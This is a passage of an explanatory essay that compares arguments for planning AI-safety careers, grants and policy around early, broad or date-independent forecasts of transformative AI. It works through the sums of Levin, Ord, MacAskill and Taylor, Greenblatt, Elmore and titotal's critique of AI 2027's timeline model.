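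He adds that it is easier to switch from planning for early dates to planning for late ones than the other way round. If AI turns out to be further off than people thought, they will have time to make a new plan.

Delaney finds the reasons for focusing on early dates "a bit stronger" and suggests that people plan around the date by which they see a 30% chance of the AI arriving, instead of their median date. For Ana, whose median date for the bookkeeping AI was 2034, this would mean planning for 2031. He calls the rule very simplistic and says that in theory people should weigh an action's effects across all dates. Using a single planning date, even an early one, hides trade-offs like those a person faces when considering a return to university.

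### A two-year degree, step by step

Levin imagines someone who wants to influence AI policy and is considering a master's degree from January 2027 to December 2028. Afterwards she would achieve 40% more each year than if she had gone straight into a junior policy job. This advantage would last until the end of 2036, after which the rest of her CV would matter more. To keep the sums simple, he assumes she would achieve the same amount every year if she took the job, and nothing while studying.

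The simplest method is to treat a median date for transformative AI, in this case the end of 2033, as the end of her useful career. Without the degree, she works for seven years. With it, she works for five years at 1.4 times the rate, which also comes to seven years' worth of work, so the two choices tie.

That method treats 2033 as certain, but AI could arrive in 2029 and make the degree almost useless, or after 2036 and leave her eight years to benefit from it. When Levin replaces the single date with a spread of dates, the degree is narrowly the better choice.

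Levin then questions whether the arrival date is what she should care about. She wants to influence decisions about AI, and people won't make all of those on the day it arrives. They have probably made some already, and will make others shortly before or after the first system that could threaten human survival. Still others will come later, when people who have avoided disaster decide what to do with the technology. He asks how much of the total importance of these decisions falls in each period.

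For this he uses figures Greenblatt endorsed in conversation: 15% before 2029, 25% from 2029 to 2032, 20% from 2033 to 2036 and 40% after that. They are later than Greenblatt's forecast of AI itself, which gives even odds that AI will have fully automated AI research and development by March 2031. Counting each percentage point as one point, she gets 15 + 25 + 20 = 60 points by the end of 2036 if she goes straight to work. If she does the degree, she loses the first 15 points but gets 40% more from the other 45, for a total of 63, which is 5% more than going straight to work. The years after 2036 don't affect the comparison, because by then she is equally effective either way.

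Finally, Levin adjusts for leverage by giving decisions before 2029 a weight of 3, those from 2029 to 2036 a weight of 1, and later ones a weight of one third. He multiplies each share by its weight and rescales the results to add up to 100%. He calls the rescaled shares a DIAL distribution, for "decision importance, adjusted for leverage".

| Period | Share of important decisions | Leverage weight | Share after weighting |
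|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 44% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 1 | 24% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 1 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 13% |

The two years that she would spend studying now count for 45 points instead of 15. Going straight to work earns her 45 + 25 + 20 = 90 points, and the degree still earns her 63. The weights reverse the answer because they triple the value of the years she gives up without changing what she gains from the degree. To tie, the degree would have to double her later effectiveness instead of raising it by 40%.

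### How much depends on the numbers

The argument would hold with a weight much lower than 3. The degree gains her 18 points (40% of 45) and loses her 15 points times the weight on the years before 2029, so it is the worse choice if that weight is above 1.2 (18/15). The weight of one third on the years after 2036 does not affect this threshold. If the benefit of the degree never faded, those years would count too, and the threshold would rise to about 1.6 with Levin's weights, or to 2.3 if decisions after 2036 had a weight of 1.

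There is little evidence for the weights. Levin took them from the median answers to an internal Coefficient Giving survey from 2024, which asked a slightly different question. He says the weights are "quite possibly" totally wrong, and that he finds the arguments for higher ratios about as good as those for lower ones. The rough calculation from the growth of the field gave a range of 1.6 to 3, all of it above 1.2, but it rests on an untested assumption about newcomers.

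Levin describes the weight as one for "pre-2029 worlds", which suggests cases where AI arrives before 2029, but he applies it to all decisions people make before 2029, including those made in 2028 about an AI that arrives in 2040. Neglectedness supports this broader use, since few people will be working on AI in 2028 no matter when AI arrives. Tractability supports it less, because knowing today's companies and techniques helps little with a system that other companies may build in another way.

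The shares of important decisions matter as much as the weights. If the share before 2029 were 17.5% instead of 15%, and the other shares shrank in proportion, the degree would do no better than tie, even without any adjustment for leverage. That is a small change compared with how far such estimates move. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, from early 2026, Greenblatt nearly doubled his probability that AI would fully automate its own research and development by the end of 2028, from about 15% to just under 30%, after seeing AI systems complete programming projects that would take a person months or years, provided the results were easy to check. He also called his guesses "pretty reflectively unstable", meaning that they shift when he thinks about them again. The shares measure when decisions will matter, not when AI will arrive, but such a large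 change in expected arrival dates would probably change the shares too.

Levin's assumption that she achieves the same amount every year is harder to accept. Most people achieve less in their first two years in a job than later. If this student would be only 40% as effective in 2027 and 2028 as in later years, she would lose 18 points by taking the degree instead of 45, and the two choices would tie even with a weight of 3. If she would be less effective than that, she should take the degree. By these sums, going straight to work is therefore better for someone who already has useful skills, but not clearly better for a beginner.

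### Who can act quickly

Two people with the same forecast may therefore have good reason to plan around different dates. Delaney says that staff at leading AI companies and officials in key government posts should concentrate on very early dates, and schoolchildren on later ones. An official can change a policy this year, but a schoolchild can do little before 2029 except prepare. Forethought makes a similar distinction between experienced researchers, who can start at once, and funders, who may find it hard to spend large sums effectively until there are enough people and organisations to receive them.

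Practical obstacles matter too. *College life with short AGI timelines* is by a Harvard student who would probably have left by the third year to work on AI safety full time, but who, as an international student, was more or less forced to finish a degree. The student ruled out computer science and statistics because they had too many time-consuming requirements, and designed a special degree course instead. This freed hundreds of hours for AI safety, so the student could act on an early date and still get the degree.

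Other students have left university. In Marketplace's *How AI true believers are preparing for an economic revolution* (2023), a student named Clymer said he didn't want to spend two more years on a diploma because he wanted to work on AI safety while he could still help prevent a catastrophe, and while the job still existed. His officemate at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, had left Stanford for similar reasons. Alice Blair, who entered the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2023, also left and now works at the Center as a technical writer. In Futurism's *AGI In the Sky*, she said she feared she "might not be alive to graduate because of AGI".

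More than three years after Clymer's interview, people still have jobs in AI safety, so he would have had time to finish his diploma first. He may still have chosen well if the work was much more neglected in 2023 than in 2025, since two extra years of it could then have been worth more than the diploma. But his fear that the job would vanish was a poor reason to hurry, at least over those two years.

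Nikola Jurković, a Harvard graduate who was active in the university's AI safety club, makes a simpler argument in the same Futurism article. If AI is going to automate your career by the end of the decade, he says, each year at college is "one year subtracted from your short career". That is true, but it leaves out whatever the student gains from college and the chance that the career will be long. In Levin's calculation with a single date, the degree also took two years out of a seven-year career, but the gain exactly offset the loss.

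### Costs that are hard to reverse

Levin's calculation includes only the student's effect on AI. It leaves out the student's income, her health and her prospects if the work doesn't suit her, and leverage gives her no reason to triple the weight of early dates when she considers those. The bookkeeper deciding whether to retrain, like anyone else who isn't trying to influence AI, should also use the plain probability. Most people who plan around AI forecasts are in the bookkeeper's position, so the case for giving early dates extra weight applies to few of them.

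Even people in AI safety have personal reasons to be cautious about acting on early dates. Someone who is convinced that AI is close might spend her savings, stop paying into a pension or put off having a child. If AI then comes late, she may never make up the loss. A large movement can withstand some of its members betting on early arrival and losing, because it benefits from the bets that succeed, but the members who lose still have to support themselves.

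In *less wronger numb89's shortform*, an online discussion, someone who left university because of AI advises others not to. The writer notes that AI could arrive much faster or slower than *AI 2027* suggests, and that people who care about their own wellbeing should stay prepared for the slow case. A contributor to *How do I plan my life in a world with rapid AI* would strongly discourage almost anyone who wants a career with a large impact from leaving college without an excellent alternative. The contributor suspects that a degree may become more valuable as a signal to employers as AI improves. These are two individuals' opinions, though the first writer has experience of leaving.

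Both pieces of advice are mainly about giving up a first degree, but the student in Levin's example already has one and is deciding whether to start a master's. She also has less to lose by waiting, since she can usually apply again. Levin is on a four-year leave of absence from a master's course and says he will probably not return, but he doesn't claim that nobody should take such a degree.

### If AI comes late after all

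Defenders of early dates reply that most of their work would not be wasted. Forethought is sceptical of the general claim that early dates have higher leverage, but accepts that research aimed at an early arrival builds a community that could turn to other problems if AI came later. People who learn to test today's AI systems for dangerous behaviour will still have most of those skills in 2035, and may be training others by then. If work aimed at early dates kept half its value when AI came late, and work aimed at late dates were worth nothing when AI came early, that would be a further reason to start with the early work.

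The reply is weaker for work that depends closely on present conditions. A detailed safety plan for one company's current model will be little use if another company builds the decisive system by a different method. Early work can also do harm. People who believe AI is close might help a company they trust get ahead of its rivals, and so speed up the race that worries them. And some preparations for a late arrival can't wait until everyone knows it will be late. As Delaney concedes, a movement that needs fifteen years to grow won't be ready in 2040 if nobody starts it until 2032.

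Levin acknowledges that a master's degree is one of the more flexible ways to prepare for later dates, because it would be useful in many different futures if nothing decisive happened before 2029. He considers research aimed at a distant arrival riskier, because the researcher gives up the early years, when few others are at work, and has to guess what AI will look like when it comes.

A donor can act on early dates with only part of her money. *Donation timing under uncertainty about AI timelines* describes a donor's model that spreads gifts over the years before a possible AI takeoff whose date nobody knows. One version gives a large amount at first and rapidly less afterwards, and another spreads the gifts more evenly. In both, the donor recalculates before each gift, because every year without a takeoff changes the forecast. She can change her plan because she has kept some of the money.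 A student who takes a leave of absence can also change her plan later, as long as the university agrees to keep her place.

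## The case for planning across a wide range of dates

Levin's student needs some idea of how likely AI is to arrive in each period before she can weigh one against another. Toby Ord, of Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, thinks nobody has enough evidence to estimate this precisely. In *Broad Timelines*, he argues that people should accept a wide range of dates and plan for all of it, instead of taking sides between early and late forecasts.

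He is forecasting the arrival of AI that has doubled the rate of scientific and technological progress and could take over the world if it had the wrong goals. He chose this event as a deadline because such AI will probably disrupt any plan that hasn't yet produced results. His median date is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from three to a hundred years away, or roughly 2029 to 2126.

### Why disagreement widens a forecast

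Suppose one expert is sure that transformative AI will arrive between 2028 and 2032, and another is sure that it will arrive between 2040 and 2050. Someone who can't tell which is right should give each range a 50% chance. She shouldn't average the two forecasts, because that would give a date of about 2037, which both experts rule out.

Ord thinks most people are in the position of someone who hears two equally well-informed experts give different narrow ranges of dates. To adopt one range, that person would have to be almost certain that the other expert doesn't see the matter more clearly, when there is a 50% chance that the other expert does. The experts also come from different fields, and no one person can judge all of their evidence. They still disagree, although Ord grants that they respond to new evidence. Even forecasters known for predicting late dates now often expect human-level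 AI within ten or twenty years.

The argument is weaker for people with good reason to think they know more than those they disagree with. Greenblatt, in a comment on Ord's essay, says that deferring to other experts doesn't make his own dates much later. Some of the disagreement is also about definitions, which is no reason to be less sure about when a particular event will happen.

Ord's other reason is that many of the experts have wide forecasts themselves, including some whom the public associates with one year. When Ord wrote the essay, Daniel Kokotajlo thought 2028 was the most likely year for AI to match top human experts at virtually all mental work, but he gave only a 27% chance that it would happen by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to some time after 2050.

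Ord divides this forecast by American presidential term. It gives a 28% chance that the AI arrives during the present term, which ends in January 2029, 35% for the next term, 13% for the one after that and 24% for all later ones. A planner who prepared only for the next term, the most likely one, would have a 65% chance of being wrong.

Those figures are out of date now that the November forecast from Kokotajlo's group gives a 35–65% chance of a very similar event before 2028. Even at 65%, there is a 35% chance that it comes later or never, so planners would still need to consider later years, though not as much. Ord may also want to revise his forecast. He repeated his median of 2038 in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin, 2026), an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in July, before METR's report on Anthropic came out.

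Ord says the best short summary of such a wide forecast is "We don't know". That is better than naming 2038, which most people would take to mean 2037 to 2039. But it leaves out the chance of transformative AI within five years, which Ord puts at about 20%. If the council with the retraining scheme had an action threshold of 10%, it could act on that figure without knowing anything about the following ninety-five years.

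### Choosing a convenient date, and waiting for a better one

Ord worries that a government minister who hears that the experts can't agree may be tempted to pick whichever credible date is most convenient. *Broad Timelines* compares this to a mayor who learns that the volcano beside the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year, but carries on as usual because the experts also think it may not erupt. Under the council's rule, the mayor can ignore the warning only if preparing would cost more than a fifth of the loss it would prevent.

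In the July interview, Ord gave a version of the example in which some experts expect an eruption within a year and others in ten years or more. The town can't build earthworks to divert the lava within a year, so it needs an evacuation plan in case the eruption comes early. If it only plans an evacuation and the eruption comes late, it will have wasted years in which it could have built the earthworks. Planning for a wide range of dates can therefore mean preparing in two different ways, one of which may turn out to be useless.

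The minister might also decide to wait until the experts agree. Ord thinks they probably won't agree until the event is imminent, when governments will have only their crudest responses left.

However, waiting is sometimes right. The council that could rush its scheme through for £30 million did better to wait, as it would have at any price below £50 million. But it was certain to get a clear answer in time. A minister's experts may still disagree when the deadline comes, and some measures can't be rushed. Ord's warning therefore applies mainly to slow measures. A government can start those now and put off the quick ones until it knows more.

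### A book that takes five years

Ord once thought AI was too close for him to write another book after *The Precipice*, his book about threats to humanity's survival. He now thinks he overrated that argument. He estimates that a book takes about five years to have a real effect, including the time to plan it, find a publisher, write it and wait for people to read it and act on it. He gives a 20% chance that transformative AI arrives before then, and assumes the book would be worthless if it does and keep its full value if it doesn't. The book's expected value is therefore 80% of what it would be without that risk. This makes it a better choice than a project that has its effect immediately if, ignoring the risk, the book would be more than 1.25 times as valuable (1/0.8).

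Greenblatt's dates are much earlier, with even odds that AI fully automates its own research and development within five years. If that made the book useless, its expected value would be halved, so it would otherwise have to be twice as valuable as the quick project to match it. This probably underestimates the book's value, since Greenblatt's event could come some time before Ord's, and a book might still influence people in between.

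Ord thinks slow projects can often pass such tests. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, he accepts that a five-year project might lose 20% or even 50% of its value because AI comes first, but says it would easily make up for this if it otherwise achieved 10 or 100 times as much. He cites Giving What We Can, which he and Will MacAskill founded in 2009 to encourage people to give to effective charities, and which more than 10,000 people have joined. He also cites the study of AI governance, which was barely a field when he first heard of it ten years ago and now has hundreds of practitioners.

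Ord chose these examples from the successes, so they show that slow projects can have very large effects, but not how large an effect to expect from the next one. If one slow project in fifty achieves a hundred times as much as a quick project, and the other forty-nine achieve nothing, slow projects achieve twice as much as quick ones on average. That would justify a slow project on Ord's dates, but on Greenblatt's it would barely match a quick one.

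The 80% figure also leaves out leverage. Ord points out that the present neglect of AI safety and governance sometimes matters more than the risk of finishing too late. If work that pays off now counts for three times as much, as it did with Levin's weights, the book has to be 3.75 times as valuable as the quick project on Ord's dates and six times as valuable on Greenblatt's. Tripling the weight raises the value the book needs by more than switching from Ord's forecast to Greenblatt's does. The weight also has less evidence behind it than the date, so two people who disagree about whether to write a book may be wrong to focus on the date.

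Ord guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to pay off, it will still be their best about half the time once they account for AI's possible arrival. He reasons that people's best options are often several times better than their second best.

### Preparing for a different world

A late arrival would also change what kind of work is useful. Ord expects that if transformative AI came in 2028, the president, the leading companies and the main techniques would be much the same as today. By 2035, an investment bubble might have burst and removed today's leading companies. American limits on chip exports might have pushed China to build a strong chip industry. Unemployment caused by AI might have made voters demand laws that no politician would propose now.

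Ord concludes in *Broad Timelines* that people who take late dates seriously should be more open to ideas that wouldn't work in today's politics, and less keen on plans that depend on today's companies. He also advises them to avoid claims that will discredit them if AI comes late, to spend less time following the daily AI news, and to be slower to compromise their principles to please whoever is in charge.

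The same possibilities make long-range work harder to plan. A law drafted for mass unemployment in 2035 is of little use if mass unemployment does not occur. Founding a field or training students is safer, because the people involved can change direction when they see what has happened. For late dates, developing capable people is more likely to be robust than writing a detailed plan.

### Dividing the work

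In the July interview, Ord recommended that individuals specialise, while governments and the AI safety community make sure that somebody is working on each plausible period. He thought people who can achieve something now should carry on, and someone with a rare chance to build an institution or rise to a senior post over ten years shouldn't give it up because AI might come first. He has no objection to working towards one date, but thinks it is a mistake to treat that date as certain or to let everyone else make the same bet.

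To see why the second mistake matters, suppose that early and late arrival deserve equal weight once leverage is included, but that seventy of a hundred people in a field are preparing for early arrival and thirty for late. Suppose also that a newcomer's contribution is inversely proportional to the number of people already doing the same work. She would then achieve about 2.3 times as much (70/30) by joining the smaller group. If the field were divided equally, she would achieve the same in either group.

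Ord suspects that AI safety professionals already lean too far towards early dates, though only tentatively, because it is hard to know what everyone is doing. He thinks governments give early dates far too little attention. The same forecast could therefore support advising a ministry to prepare for early arrival and a safety researcher to start a ten-year project.

Slow work is also psychologically hard to choose. People can easily imagine feeling foolish after spending four years on a project that AI makes pointless, but they are less likely to imagine the movement they could have founded and didn't. Ord says that feeling like a "chump" doesn't mean the decision was bad.

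### What a future without takeover is worth

The argument so far assumes that avoiding a catastrophe in 2028 is worth the same as avoiding one in 2040. MacAskill and Mia Taylor question this in their January 2026 note for Forethought. They compare three scenarios in which AI fully automates AI research and development by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045.

In the 2027 scenario, one of today's leading American companies very probably builds transformative AI, progress is then very fast, and governments have hardly adapted. In the 2035 scenario, an American project is still the most likely to be ahead, but China has a substantial chance, and society has had years to get used to AI of roughly today's ability. In the 2045 scenario, China and the United States are about equally likely to lead, and AI probably improves more slowly once it has automated its own development.

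MacAskill and Taylor then separate two kinds of work. The first is preventing an *AI takeover*, in which AI systems seize control from humanity. Its value is how much it reduces the chance of takeover, multiplied by how good the future would be without one. The second is making that future better, for example by preventing a small group from using AI to stage a coup. Its value is how much it improves that future, multiplied by the chance that no takeover happens.

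Each of them estimated how good the future would be without a takeover by guessing four probabilities for each scenario and multiplying them. Each probability assumes that things went well in the rows above it.

| Chance if there is no AI takeover (Taylor / MacAskill) | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than twenty people do not end up controlling nearly everything | 76% / 80.1% | 80% / 86.5% | 75% / 80.1% |
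| No other catastrophe, such as a pandemic or a great war, ruins the future | 97% / 98.5% | 96% / 97% | 95% / 95.5% |
| Enough people with good enough values have power | 57% / 16.0% | 65% / 19.5% | 55% / 13.7% |
| They think well about what to do and can compromise with others | 50% / 34.5% | 55% / 41.6% | 40% / 40.1% |
| Value of the future, as published | 0.21 / 0.044 | 0.27 / 0.068 | 0.14 / 0.043 |

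In the first row, the differences between the scenarios nearly cancel out. In the 2027 scenario, Taylor gives China a 10% chance of gaining a decisive lead over everyone else, and a 50% chance that a tiny group would control nearly everything if it did. She gives the United States an 85% chance of such a lead, and a 22% chance of a coup if it gets one. The total risk is about 24% (0.10 × 0.50 + 0.85 × 0.22), which leaves a 76% chance of avoiding both outcomes. In the 2035 scenario, she lowers the chance of an American coup to 10% but raises China's chance of a decisive lead to 30%, so the total risk falls only slightly.

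The future is worth 29% more in the 2035 scenario than in the 2027 one by Taylor's figures (0.27/0.21) and 54% more by MacAskill's (0.068/0.044), which they summarise as 30–50%. Both also rate the 2035 scenario above the 2045 one. However, Taylor's four figures for 2045 multiply to 0.16, not the published 0.14, so the difference between Taylor's 2035 and 2045 estimates is smaller than the published figures imply.

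### The break-even for early work

Someone who wants to prevent a takeover can use these ratios to see how much more she has to achieve in the 2027 scenario for it to have higher leverage. If she could lower the chance of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario, she would need to lower it by about 1.3 points in the 2027 scenario on Taylor's figures, or 1.5 on MacAskill's. This comparison leaves out how likely each scenario is. If she thought the 2035 scenario was twice as likely, she would need to lower the chance by about 2.6 to 3.1 points in the 2027 scenario.

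Forethought finds it plausible that experienced researchers and policymakers can pass the test, because they can start at once and a 2027 arrival would leave the field short of skilled people. The earlier calculation from the field's growth also supports this. Extended from five years to eight, it suggests that a person's work counts for about 2 to 6 times as much now as later. That is well above the threshold of 1.5, but the calculation still depends on the same untested assumption about newcomers.

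Funders, by contrast, need time to build organisations that can use tens of billions of dollars well. A later arrival would give them that time. If AI then improved slowly after reaching human level, and people could keep it under control, funders might also be able to pay for huge numbers of AI systems to do safety research, with no need to find and train each researcher. MacAskill and Taylor therefore think funders who want to prevent a takeover should concentrate on dates nearer 2035.

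They tentatively recommend even later dates, such as 2045, for people who want to improve a future without takeover. They expect the chance of avoiding takeover to rise with time, as safety research accumulates and slower progress gives people longer to react. If that chance were 60% in the 2027 scenario and 90% in the 2045 one, the same improvement to the future would be worth 50% more in 2045. But they aren't sure that people could make the same improvement by then, because the safety community is close to today's leading companies and might have little influence over a government project or a Chinese one.

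All of these figures are the authors' judgements. They call their work a "rough research note" and say that estimates made on another day could easily have put the 2027 scenario first. Most of the 2035 scenario's advantage comes from the last two probabilities in the table, which concern values and how well people think. Taylor calls her numbers for both "illegible guesses", and MacAskill says he is particularly unsure about the last. With the first two probabilities alone, the 2035 future would be worth only 4–6% more than the 2027 one, and the break-even would almost disappear.

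The calculation also depends on a moral view. MacAskill and Taylor assume that nearly all the expected value of the future comes from the chance that it will be near-perfect. Someone who mainly wants people alive today to survive would see much less difference between the scenarios. The note supports including the value of the future in the calculation more strongly than it supports the 30–50% figure.

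### Whether early work is still useful later

Greenblatt agrees with much of Ord's essay, including the wide forecasts, but still thinks most people should focus on early dates. His reasons include leverage, his own forecast, and the consequences of planning for the wrong date. He thinks work aimed at early dates usually remains useful if AI comes late, and seldom does much harm, while work aimed at late dates tends to be less useful in practice if AI comes early.

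Whether it is better to plan for early or late AI depends on how likely each is and how much value a project keeps if AI arrives at the other time. Suppose an early-date project and a late-date project would be equally valuable if AI arrived when their planners expected. Early arrival has a 25% chance, and the late-date project keeps a tenth of its value if AI comes early. Without any adjustment for leverage, the late-date project is worth an average of 0.25 × 0.1 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.775 of its full value. The early-date project is worth 0.25 plus 0.75 times the share of its value that it keeps if AI comes late, so it has to keep 70% to match the late-date project.

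| Chance of early arrival | Share of value that the early-date project must keep, equal leverage | Same, if early arrival has triple leverage |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 78% | 33% |
| 25% | 70% | 10% |
| 50% | 10% | None |

Greenblatt's argument about transfer matters most to people who think early arrival is unlikely. For someone who shares his 50% chance of AI within five years, early work is the better choice even if it keeps very little of its value when AI comes late. But the table assumes that the projects are equally good in their own scenarios, which Ord would dispute. If the late-date project would achieve twice as much when AI came late, and the chance of early arrival were 25%, the early-date project wouldn't be the better choice even if it had triple leverage and kept all its value.

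Neither side has measured how well work transfers. Greenblatt can point to skills and communities that outlast the plans they were built for. Ord's side has the example of AI governance research, which began about ten years ago as a slow project and whose experts several governments now urgently want. People who act on early dates today are relying on work that would have looked too slow to someone in 2016 who expected AI within three years. A field or movement often produces something useful before it is mature, so slow work can still help if AI arrives early.

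The two men also disagree less about work that is slow to pay off than their general advice suggests. In another comment, Greenblatt says that building a community of people concerned with humanity's long-term future gets too little money and effort, and he is sympathetic to the idea that the same is true of work with university and school students. He values such programmes because they produce flexible people who are determined to do good. Those people would be useful over a wide range of dates, although a school student won't be much help if powerful AI arrives in 2028.

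He thinks the most persuasive objection to his position is the one MacAskill and Taylor develop. If a large share of the work should go towards improving a future without takeover, and that work has more leverage when AI comes late, then fewer people should concentrate on early dates. He doesn't currently accept either premise, but says he is very uncertain.

### What evidence would decide

In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord argues for later dates partly because AI's recent leaps have come in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers and so train the system on millions of attempts. Few other skills work like this. To learn to run a café this way, an AI would first have to run 100,000 unprofitable ones. Ord also expects growth in computing power to slow, because companies can't keep raising their spending or diverting chips from other uses at the recent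 rate.

If AI could reliably choose which experiments to run, or manage a business well for a year, that would undermine the first of these reasons. If AI stayed weak at these tasks while growth in computing power slowed, Greenblatt's 50% would be hard to defend. METR's finding of a speed-up at Anthropic favours early dates, but it would be stronger evidence if other companies showed a similar speed-up and outsiders could see the data behind it.

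Evidence about transfer would have to come from old projects. Funders could list everything they supported in, say, 2016 and 2023, including the failures, and check how much of each project people still use and how long it took to become useful. This would test Ord's claim that slow projects can achieve 10 or 100 times as much, and Greenblatt's claim that early-date work keeps its value. The test would be imperfect because none of those projects has yet had to cope with transformative AI.

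Ord and Levin are both unsure how many people in AI safety are now preparing for which dates. This is the simplest thing to find out, because researchers could survey them directly. If 70% were already preparing for early arrival, the next recruit might do better to prepare for late arrival, even if nobody's forecast had changed.

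## The case that dates should change little

Greenblatt and Ord disagree about which dates to plan for, but both let forecasts shape their plans. Others think dates should change very little, either because the best actions are the same whenever AI arrives or because the forecasts are too poor to guide decisions. People often treat these two arguments as one, but they need different answers because someone could accept one and reject the other. For example, a campaigner could think forecasts are excellent but find that they make no difference to her plans, while a minister could think they are terrible and badly want a better one.

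### Actions that suit any date

Holly Elmore, who leads the campaign group PauseAI US, argued in April 2025 that good plans don't depend on dates. She protests and lobbies for companies to stop developing more advanced AI until it is safe to continue. In her view, the risk of catastrophe had been too high and too close for at least two years, so a forecast that moved AI's arrival by a year or two would not change what she does. She thinks a plan that has to change with every new forecast is probably too fragile to be worth pursuing.

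Her argument is strongest when all the credible forecasts support the same decision. Suppose a pause is worth having if there is at least a 5% chance of dangerous AI within five years. Ord puts the chance of transformative AI in that time at about 20%, and Greenblatt thinks AI is as likely as not to have automated its own research by then. If AI of either kind would be dangerous, both estimates are well above 5%, so the two men's disagreement about dates doesn't affect whether either should support a pause.

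Elmore also thinks forecasts lead people to abandon good projects. They treat the median date as a deadline and assume that anything unfinished by then has no value, so they drop work that would peak in 2029 and spend months looking for something quicker. A campaign might, for example, achieve 1 unit of good in 2027, 2 in 2028, 4 in 2029 and 6 in each later year. Its organiser could instead spend half of 2027 searching for a quicker project and then achieve 2 units a year. Both plans would achieve 3 units by the end of 2028, so she would gain nothing by switching even if AI arrived then, and by the end of 2029 the campaign would be ahead by 7 to 5. But if the quicker project achieved 4 units a year, it would stay ahead until the middle of 2031, and she would need to know how likely AI was to arrive before then.

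In *AGI Timelines Are Mostly Not Strategically Relevant To Alignment*, johnswentworth (2022) makes a similar argument about *alignment* research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Researchers could at any time build their best current idea, test it a little and put it to use, for which he allows about 18 months. If AI is further away than that, he thinks they should work on understanding the problem better, whether they have ten years or a hundred. For recruiting and training new researchers, he puts the cut-off at about five years. He grants that the difference between ten years and thirty may greatly affect humanity's chances of survival, but thinks it affects few decisions.

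In 2022, few forecasters gave much chance to anything within 18 months. In their November forecast, Lifland and colleagues give roughly even odds of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028, less than 14 months later. Under the 18-month rule, a researcher who believes them should probably be building the best safeguard available now, while one who trusts the Forecasting Research Institute's panel instead should be doing basic research. Dates mattered little under this rule when nearly all forecasts were longer than 18 months, but forecasts now fall on both sides of that cut-off.

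Commenters on the post also objected that many researchers study *transformers*, the design behind today's language models, and their methods may not work on whatever replaces them. The sooner powerful AI arrives, the more likely it is to use today's design. johnswentworth replied that researchers should ask directly which design will get there first. That is a better question for them, but it's hard to answer without some idea of how long inventors have to come up with a new design.

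### Decisions that turn on the date

Even *Why AGI Timeline Research/Discourse Might Be Overrated*, an earlier post on the same theme, accepts that dates could affect people's careers, their research and the policies they promote. For Levin's student, for example, a small shift in when the important decisions are made could cancel the benefit of her master's degree.

Elmore's campaign faces a similar choice, because the best way to win a pause depends on when the decisive choices about AI are made, even if its demand stays the same. If they come before January 2029, the present American administration will make many of them, and campaigners need arguments that appeal to it. If they come in the 2030s, campaigners might do better to cultivate politicians now in junior posts, and they also have to judge whether the people in charge by then will remember anything campaigners say today.

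A foundation has to decide how fast to spend its money. Suppose it earns 5% a year after inflation on unspent money, and its grants will be useless once transformative AI arrives. Keeping £1 for a year gives it £1.05 to spend if AI hasn't arrived, so waiting is better only if the chance of arrival that year is below about 4.8% (1 − 1/1.05). Ord's 20% over five years is about 4.4% a year, and Greenblatt's 50% over the same period is about 12.9% a year. If the two events are treated as the same, a foundation that believed Ord would do slightly better to wait, and one that believed Greenblatt should spend at once. If grants kept half their value after AI arrived, the cut-off would rise to about 9.5%, which is still between the two yearly figures.

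Forecasts may also matter to people who haven't yet decided whether AI is a danger. Elmore's colleagues don't need persuading, but many officials don't expect anything dramatic within ten years, and a forecast backed by evidence may get their attention. Elmore replies that dates frighten newcomers and lead everyone else to quibble about the forecast instead of facing the danger. A trial comparing a leaflet that includes dates with the same leaflet without them would help settle this.

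Most revisions of a forecast should not change what people do, since few cross the threshold at which anyone would act differently. But people can learn that dates don't matter to them only by comparing their threshold with a forecast, so they need at least a rough forecast.

### Six curves through the same data

Even people whose decisions depend on dates may have no forecast good enough to use. In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (June 2025), titotal, a computational physicist, criticized in detail the computer model behind the AI 2027 scenario's dates. The physicist had planned to dismiss the scenario and wait for its predictions to fail, but it kept spreading.

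One of the model's two methods starts from METR's *time horizon*, the length of task that an AI completes at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a person. For a success rate of 80%, the model started with a horizon of 15 minutes in 2025, which first doubled after 4.5 months. On one of its curves, to which the forecasters gave about a 40% chance, each doubling took 10% less time than the one before.

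The first doubling on that curve takes 4.5 months, and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. Any number of doublings therefore takes less than 45 months (4.5/0.1), so the horizon becomes infinite within 45 months however short it is at the start. A Reddit user tested this by changing the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, sixty billion times shorter. The model's most likely date for a *superhuman coder*, an AI that does an AI researcher's job thirty times faster and more cheaply than a person, was still the middle of 2026, though its median was 2035.

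As titotal concedes, a curve that eventually breaks down can be a fair approximation for a few years. But the forecasters gave little reason for choosing this one, and they treated the 10% as exact although the result depended heavily on it. Lifland checked the critique before publication and agreed to several corrections, and his next version of the model allowed for uncertainty about that figure.

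The critique also shows six curves that each arguably fit METR's data. Two of the forecasters disagreed about the horizon at which a superhuman coder would arrive. Nikola Jurković put it at tasks that take a person a month and a half, and Lifland put it at tasks that take ten years.

| Assumption | Horizon reaches 1.5 months | Horizon reaches 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 20% less time than the last | Mid-2026 | Mid-2026 |
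| Each doubling takes 10% less time, and AI also speeds up research (*AI 2027*'s curve) | Mid-2026 | End of 2026 |
| Growth continues at the fast rate of 2024–2025 | Mid-2027 | Mid-2029 |
| Growth speeds up gradually, on a simple curve through all the data | Mid-2029 | Mid-2031 |
| Growth continues at its long-term rate | 2031 | 2035 |
| Growth levels off | Never | Never |

titotal endorses none of these curves and doesn't think them equally likely. The critique ends by advising people to make plans that are "robust to extreme uncertainty" and to avoid actions that would go badly wrong if their forecast did.

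However, extreme uncertainty doesn't make early arrival unlikely. A reader in 2025 who gave "never" a 50% chance and each of the other five curves 10% would have put the chance of reaching the lower horizon by mid-2029 at 40%. That is well above the probability at which many people, including the council, would act.

### Whether doing nothing avoids the problem

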